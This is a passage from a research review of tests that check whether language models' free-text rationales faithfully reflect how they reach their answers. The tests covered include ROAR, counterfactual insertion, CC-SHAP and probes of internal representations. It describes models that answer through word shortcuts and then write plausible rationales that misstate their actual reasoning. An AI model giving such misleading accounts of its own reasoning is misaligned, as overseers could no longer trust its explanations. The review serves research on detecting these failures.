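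So two sets of words that overlap hardly more than expected by chance can do about equal damage to the same output. The words important for the rationale could therefore lower label accuracy without being the words on which the label most depends. Counting how many top-scored words the label and the rationale share under the L1 norm would test this directly. The final version reports such a count for the two attribution methods but not for the label and the rationale, although the October 2020 version included a similar comparison using the plain sum.

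Results on CoS-E are also harder to interpret because its inputs include the answer choices. If masking hides "have fun" in the list of choices, the model can no longer copy it into the label or rationale, and both get worse for a trivial reason. E-SNLI is a cleaner test in this respect because its three labels are not part of the input.

### What retraining can and cannot measure

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, point out that ROAR cannot clearly show that an attribution method is wrong when the input contains redundant words. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely on "great", and an accurate attribution method will identify that word. But after "great" is masked, a new model can learn to use "liked", so accuracy hardly falls and the correct attribution looks wrong.

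Their solution, *Recursive ROAR*, masks 10% of the words, retrains the model, recomputes the scores and masks the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model relies on "liked", which gets a high score and is masked in the next round. They summarized the results as a percentage, where 0 means no better than random masking and 100 means that the first masking step removes everything the model can use.

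Madsen and colleagues tested four kinds of importance score on eight datasets and found that none was consistently best and that reliability depended on both the task and the model. On SNLI, the dataset that E-SNLI extends, plain gradients scored 18.7% for an older recurrent network and 50.7% for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. Integrated gradients, a method that needs more computation, scored −13.9% and 56.7%. These results support Wiegreffe and colleagues' decision to check their scores on each dataset before using them. Madsen and colleagues' work also gives some justification for the lenient pass rule, because plain ROAR can miss a real dependence when words are redundant, so a model could fail in one direction even though its label and rationale are connected.

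Masks can also leak information about the label. If an attribution method always hides "bad" in negative reviews, then any review in which "bad" is still visible must be positive, and a retrained model can learn this. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore separates the information in the mask from the information in the remaining input. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can only make an attribution method look worse, because it raises accuracy after masking. If so, leakage cannot explain why label accuracy fell in the 2021 test, and the true effect may be larger than the curves show. The argument doesn't apply to the rationale quality score, because a higher score sometimes counts as more damage.

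Retraining creates another problem for a test of association. Madsen and colleagues note that ROAR evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model, because every measurement comes from a new model. Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to know whether label and rationale are connected inside the I→OR model they had trained. The scores come from that model, but the drops in performance come from the retrained models. A drop shows that the masked words contain information a T5 model needs to learn the task, but not that the original model used those words for both outputs.

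The control missing from the noise test would also have been useful here. The researchers could have taken word scores from the rationale-only model, I→R, masked the highest-scored words, and retrained the label-only model, I→O. The two models share no fine-tuned parameters, so any drop in performance beyond that caused by random masking would have to come from the words themselves. If the drop were about as large as the one for I→OR, the agreement result would be weak evidence of a connection inside the model.

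Even if the label and the rationale depend on exactly the same input words, the model may use those words differently for each. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which scores explanations of images by how similar their attributions are to those of the answer, acknowledges that two models can depend on exactly the same part of the input and still carry out different computations. In the hamburger question, "friends" might raise the score of "have fun" because the two often occur together in the training data, but matter to the rationale only because the model tends to repeat nouns from the question.

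## From association to faithfulness: what passing the tests shows and what later tests found

Even if both tests worked perfectly, passing them would show only that a model doesn't write its rationales independently of its labels. This association is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a rationale associated with a label may still misdescribe how the model reached it or leave out most of the process.

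Passing the tests is stronger evidence of faithfulness if few unfaithful models also pass. If half of all self-rationalizing models were faithful and always passed, and 20% of the unfaithful ones also passed, a model that passed would have an 83% chance of being faithful. If 90% of the unfaithful ones passed, the chance would be 53%, barely above the 50% before the test. The 2021 experiments give no estimate of how often unfaithful models pass, because they include no model known to be unfaithful.

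Failing a test isn't conclusive either, though it counts against faithfulness. An E-SNLI label is one of three words, while a rationale is a whole sentence, so noise could garble the rationale without changing the label, even if the explanations were accurate without noise.

### A connected explanation that is false

I→OR's output order makes it easy to construct a rationale that is connected to its label and still wrong about the model. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) report that "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" are strongly correlated with contradiction in the SNLI training data, and "outdoors" with entailment. A model can get many answers right by learning these correlations instead of comparing the two sentences.

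Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", a model that relies on this shortcut outputs "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping". It then writes a standard justification for that label: "A man cannot be sleeping and playing a guitar at the same time." A crowdworker might have written the same sentence. It is true and supports the label, and the model would have written something else if the label had been "entailment". But it misrepresents how the model chose the label, because that choice did not depend on the guitar.

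This model could pass both 2021 tests. Noise that obscures "sleeping" would change both the label and the rationale. Masking "sleeping" would also damage both, because the label depends on that word and the rationale uses it. Changing the premise to "A man is taking a nap on a stage" would expose the shortcut, because the model would still answer "contradiction".

Ross and colleagues tested whether learning to write human explanations discourages such shortcuts. They trained six models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to output either only labels or labels followed by rationales. They measured accuracy on "hard" test items, where the correlated words point to the wrong answer, and on test sets that other researchers designed to catch shortcuts.

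Rationales sometimes helped when training data were scarce. With 1,000 SNLI examples, they raised the accuracy of BART-Large, one of the six models, on hard items from 73.8% to 75.9%. Shuffling the rationales so that they no longer matched their examples lowered accuracy to 71.3%, so their content probably mattered. With more data, rationales tended to make models rely more on shortcuts. For T5-Base, the same size as the 2021 model, they lowered accuracy on hard SNLI items by 1.7 to 3.5 points at every training size from 2,500 to 100,000 examples. Results on commonsense questions were more mixed. With 1,000 training examples, rationales raised T5-Base's accuracy on hard questions by 3.7 points.

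These measurements show that a self-rationalizing model can rely on shortcuts at least as much as an ordinary classifier. The model imitates human rationales, and people would hardly ever write "because the hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'". The measurements concern the labels, however, so they do not show how often the model's rationales were false.

### Passing as a matter of degree

Wiegreffe and colleagues call their tests a "necessary sanity check" and do not claim to have shown faithfulness. They write that their measurements "address only necessary and not sufficient properties". They follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a spectrum, and present the tests as a step towards placing common models on it. But passing does not show where on the spectrum a model falls. T5 passed on all three datasets, for example, and the tests do not show whether its rationales were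 more faithful on E-SNLI than on CoS-E, or more faithful than those of another model that passed.

In *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on their own model, RExC. RExC selects important words from the input, such as "boredom", "house" and "music", and passes them to a second model that generates commonsense statements, such as "Music alleviates boredom". It keeps the most relevant statements and uses them to write an explanation. It then computes its answer from its internal representations of the explanation and the input.

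Majumder and colleagues added noise to the input and, in a separate experiment, to the selected commonsense statements. With noisy E-SNLI inputs, the explanations were least useful at σ² = 25, where accuracy also fell most steeply. For feature importance agreement, they wanted removing important words to hurt performance more than removing random ones in both directions, while the 2021 rule required this in only one. They reported that RExC met both necessary conditions, with similar trends across their five datasets.

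This result is less surprising than the one for I→OR, because RExC's explanation helps to produce its answer. RExC is therefore a useful check on the tests, since a model built to connect its explanation and answer should pass. The check is imperfect because the part of RExC that picks the answer also sees the input and could ignore the explanation.

### Checking an explanation against a known cause

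Neither 2021 test compares a rationale's content with something known to have affected the label. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison possible by inserting words into the input. If an insertion changes the label, the inserted words must have influenced the model's decision, so an explanation of the new label that doesn't mention them omits something important. For example, suppose adding "greasy" before "hamburger" changes the answer from "have fun" to "indigestion". The rationale "eating with friends can cause indigestion" would fail the test because it doesn't mention greasiness.

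Atanasova and colleagues tried random insertions and also trained an editor model to find words that change the label. On CoS-E, the editor found an insertion that led to an unfaithful explanation for up to 46.38% of the inputs, depending on the model. Combining the editor's insertions with the random ones raised the highest figure in the study to 59.04%. These percentages count inputs for which a search found at least one failure, so they do not measure how often a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful, and a longer search would probably raise them. The four types of model had similar results, and none was consistently the most faithful.

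Researchers still use this test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares ways of generating explanations by their failure rates on it. A GPT model writes 20 insertions for each input, putting adjectives before nouns and adverbs before verbs.

The test counts only literal mentions, so it would reject "fatty food causes indigestion" in the hamburger example even though the explanation arguably covers "greasy". An insertion can also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on some other part of the input.

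A more serious limitation is that the test can detect when a rationale omits a cause, but not when it mentions the cause and misdescribes its role. If the hypothesis is "A man is on a stage" and the editor inserts "sleeping" before "man", the shortcut model changes its answer to "contradiction". Its rationale, that a man can't sleep and play a guitar at once, passes the test because it mentions the inserted word.

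### Scoring agreement word by word

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, returned to comparing word importance for the answer and the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, gives each example a score from −1 to 1 and needs no edited inputs or retraining. It uses *Shapley values*. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of an output when the word is added to different subsets of the other input words. The value is positive if the word makes the output more likely and negative if it makes the output less likely.

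Parcalabescu and Frank divide each value by the sum of the absolute values for all the words:

r(j) = φ(j) / Σ |φ(i)|

Here φ(j) is the Shapley value of word j. They average these ratios over the words of the answer and, separately, over the words of the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists of averages. If "hamburger", "friends" and "trying" have ratios of 0.2, 0.7 and −0.1 for the answer and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the explanation, the score is 0.86. If "friends" instead made the explanation less likely, with a ratio of −0.5, the score would be −0.68. Wiegreffe and colleagues abandoned an overlap measure that was undermined by high cosines between unrelated lists. CC-SHAP avoids this problem by keeping the signs of the ratios.

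The table shows results for explanations written after the answer, on 100 E-SNLI examples per model. Chat versions were further trained to follow instructions. The counterfactual column gives the share of examples that passed a version of the word-insertion test.

| Model | CC-SHAP, base / chat | Counterfactual test, base / chat |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 / 0.13 | 65% / 52% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 / 0.15 | 46% / 47% |
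| Mistral 7B | −0.08 / 0.18 | 40% / 60% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 / 0.16 | 12% / 32% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 / 0.01 | 23% / 29% |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 58% |

All of the CC-SHAP scores are close to zero, so the answer and the explanation drew on the input in quite different ways. This result doesn't carry over directly to the 2021 model, T5, which had been trained on E-SNLI and labeled about 91% of the examples correctly. Only two of these eleven models exceeded 41%, with chance at 33%. An explanation may also need input words that the answer does not, just to form a sentence, so even a faithful explanation doesn't have to score close to 1.

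The two tests also give conflicting results for the base version of LLaMA 2 7B, which has the lowest CC-SHAP score of the eleven models but the highest pass rate on the counterfactual test. This conflict is more striking because Parcalabescu and Frank found that, across all their tasks, CC-SHAP agreed with the counterfactual test more than with any other. A weak model such as GPT-2 can do well on tests that edit the input because its answers often stay the same after an edit, which makes it look consistent.

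Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure *self-consistency*, not faithfulness. A model could produce a fully consistent answer and explanation through separate pathways with no shared parameters, or use shared parameters and still contradict itself. They also criticize the 2021 tests for loosely defined thresholds and poorly justified design choices.

This objection only slightly weakens the 2021 paper's stated conclusion, since the paper never claimed to have established faithfulness. But if separate pathways can produce consistent results, passing the tests doesn't firmly establish a connection inside the model either. The paper's gradients come from inside the model, but two outputs can rely on the same words without sharing any computation.

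Researchers can also train a model to score well on agreement. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Llama 3.1 8B answers a commonsense question and then writes five explanations. The researchers score each explanation by the rank correlation between the word importances for the explanation and those for the answer, then train the model to prefer the highest-scoring explanation to the lowest. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so they mainly use LIME, a faster method that hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the effect on the output.

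Training raised the average correlation from 0.182 to 0.206, and the average for the worst of the five explanations from 0.050 to 0.079. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training on only the highest-scoring explanations, without the rejected ones, lowered the average correlation to 0.107. Before training, correct and incorrect answers had almost the same agreement (0.186 and 0.182), so this measure largely avoids a problem with the 2021 quality score, which penalized explanations when the answer was wrong.

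The gains mostly disappeared when the researchers measured agreement with a different attribution method. LIME and a gradient-based method picked the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree about as often on average, though the paper calls this moderate agreement. It is hard to treat a higher score as greater faithfulness when it depends so heavily on the attribution method.

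### Looking for the stated reason inside the model

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's explanations with its internal representations. One task uses questions that require two steps, such as "What is the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*?" The model should identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". If its explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers take the representations the model computed while reading the question and turn them into text. They count the explanation as faithful if Bergman appears in the text from at least one representation.

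The models answered only 7% to 22% of the questions correctly. Among those correct answers, 48.4% to 68.8% of explanations passed, depending on the model. Gemma 2 27B, the largest model tested, had the highest pass rate.

The results also suggest that the shortcut problem occurs in practice. When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, its explanation named the right intermediate person or thing 77.8% of the time, but the researchers found it in the model's representations only 64.9% of the time. In at least 12.9% of these cases, the explanation gave the correct intermediate step without detectable sign that the model had computed it. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes associate the start of the question directly with the answer. A model that links *Persona* directly to Sweden, and then explains that Bergman directed the film and was Swedish, is doing the same thing as the model that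 reacts to "sleeping".

The method may miss information that the model used, and finding Bergman in a representation doesn't prove that the answer depended on him. Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test for text classification. They took a concept mentioned in the explanation, removed it from the model's representations, and checked whether the probability of the model's answer changed.

They also tried to make explanations more faithful by adding a direction associated with faithful explanations to the model's internal activations. This turned 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations into faithful ones, as judged by the same method. In a separate comparison, their method did better than counterfactual and attribution-agreement tests in six of nine settings. That supports looking inside the model, but the older tests may still be useful, since the method lost in the other three settings.

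### Different measures, different rankings

Explanations can also be compared by simulatability, which is how well they help an observer predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicts how three smaller models will answer follow-up questions about a passage. Rationales written after the original answer improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points. A template that named the most influential sentence in the passage improved it by 9.9 to 16.9 points, while naming a single influential word made almost no difference. A fluent rationale can therefore be less useful for prediction than naming the right sentence, although usefulness for prediction is not the same as faithfulness.

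Reasoning written before the answer helped most, by 18.4 to 24.0 points, but it is a different kind of explanation because it can influence the answer. Llama's reasoning helped GPT-5-mini predict Llama's answers by 24.0 points and the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so much of the benefit seems to come from information about the task.

Even measures designed specifically for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that this can happen with any two of three established measures of attributions and selected words. *Sufficiency* measures how well the selected words support the model's prediction on their own. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the prediction weakens without them. *Infidelity* measures how badly an attribution's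 importance scores predict the effect of changing the input.

To take an invented example, a model might give the review "The film was great, I liked it and was never bored" a 90% probability of being positive.

| Selected word | Probability from that word alone | Probability without that word |
|---|---|---|
| great | 85% | 80% |
| never | 60% | 40% |

"Great" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it supports the prediction almost as well as the full review, while "never" is better by comprehensiveness, because without it the reviewer appears to have been bored. Neither measure is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" leaves unclear exactly what is being claimed about the model, and that evaluators should justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

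Their proof doesn't cover free-text rationales, and their framework leaves out retraining methods such as ROAR. Still, the conflicting results for LLaMA 2 7B suggest that tests of free-text rationales have a similar problem. These results also complicate the idea of a faithfulness spectrum, because a model's place on it could depend on which measure researchers choose.
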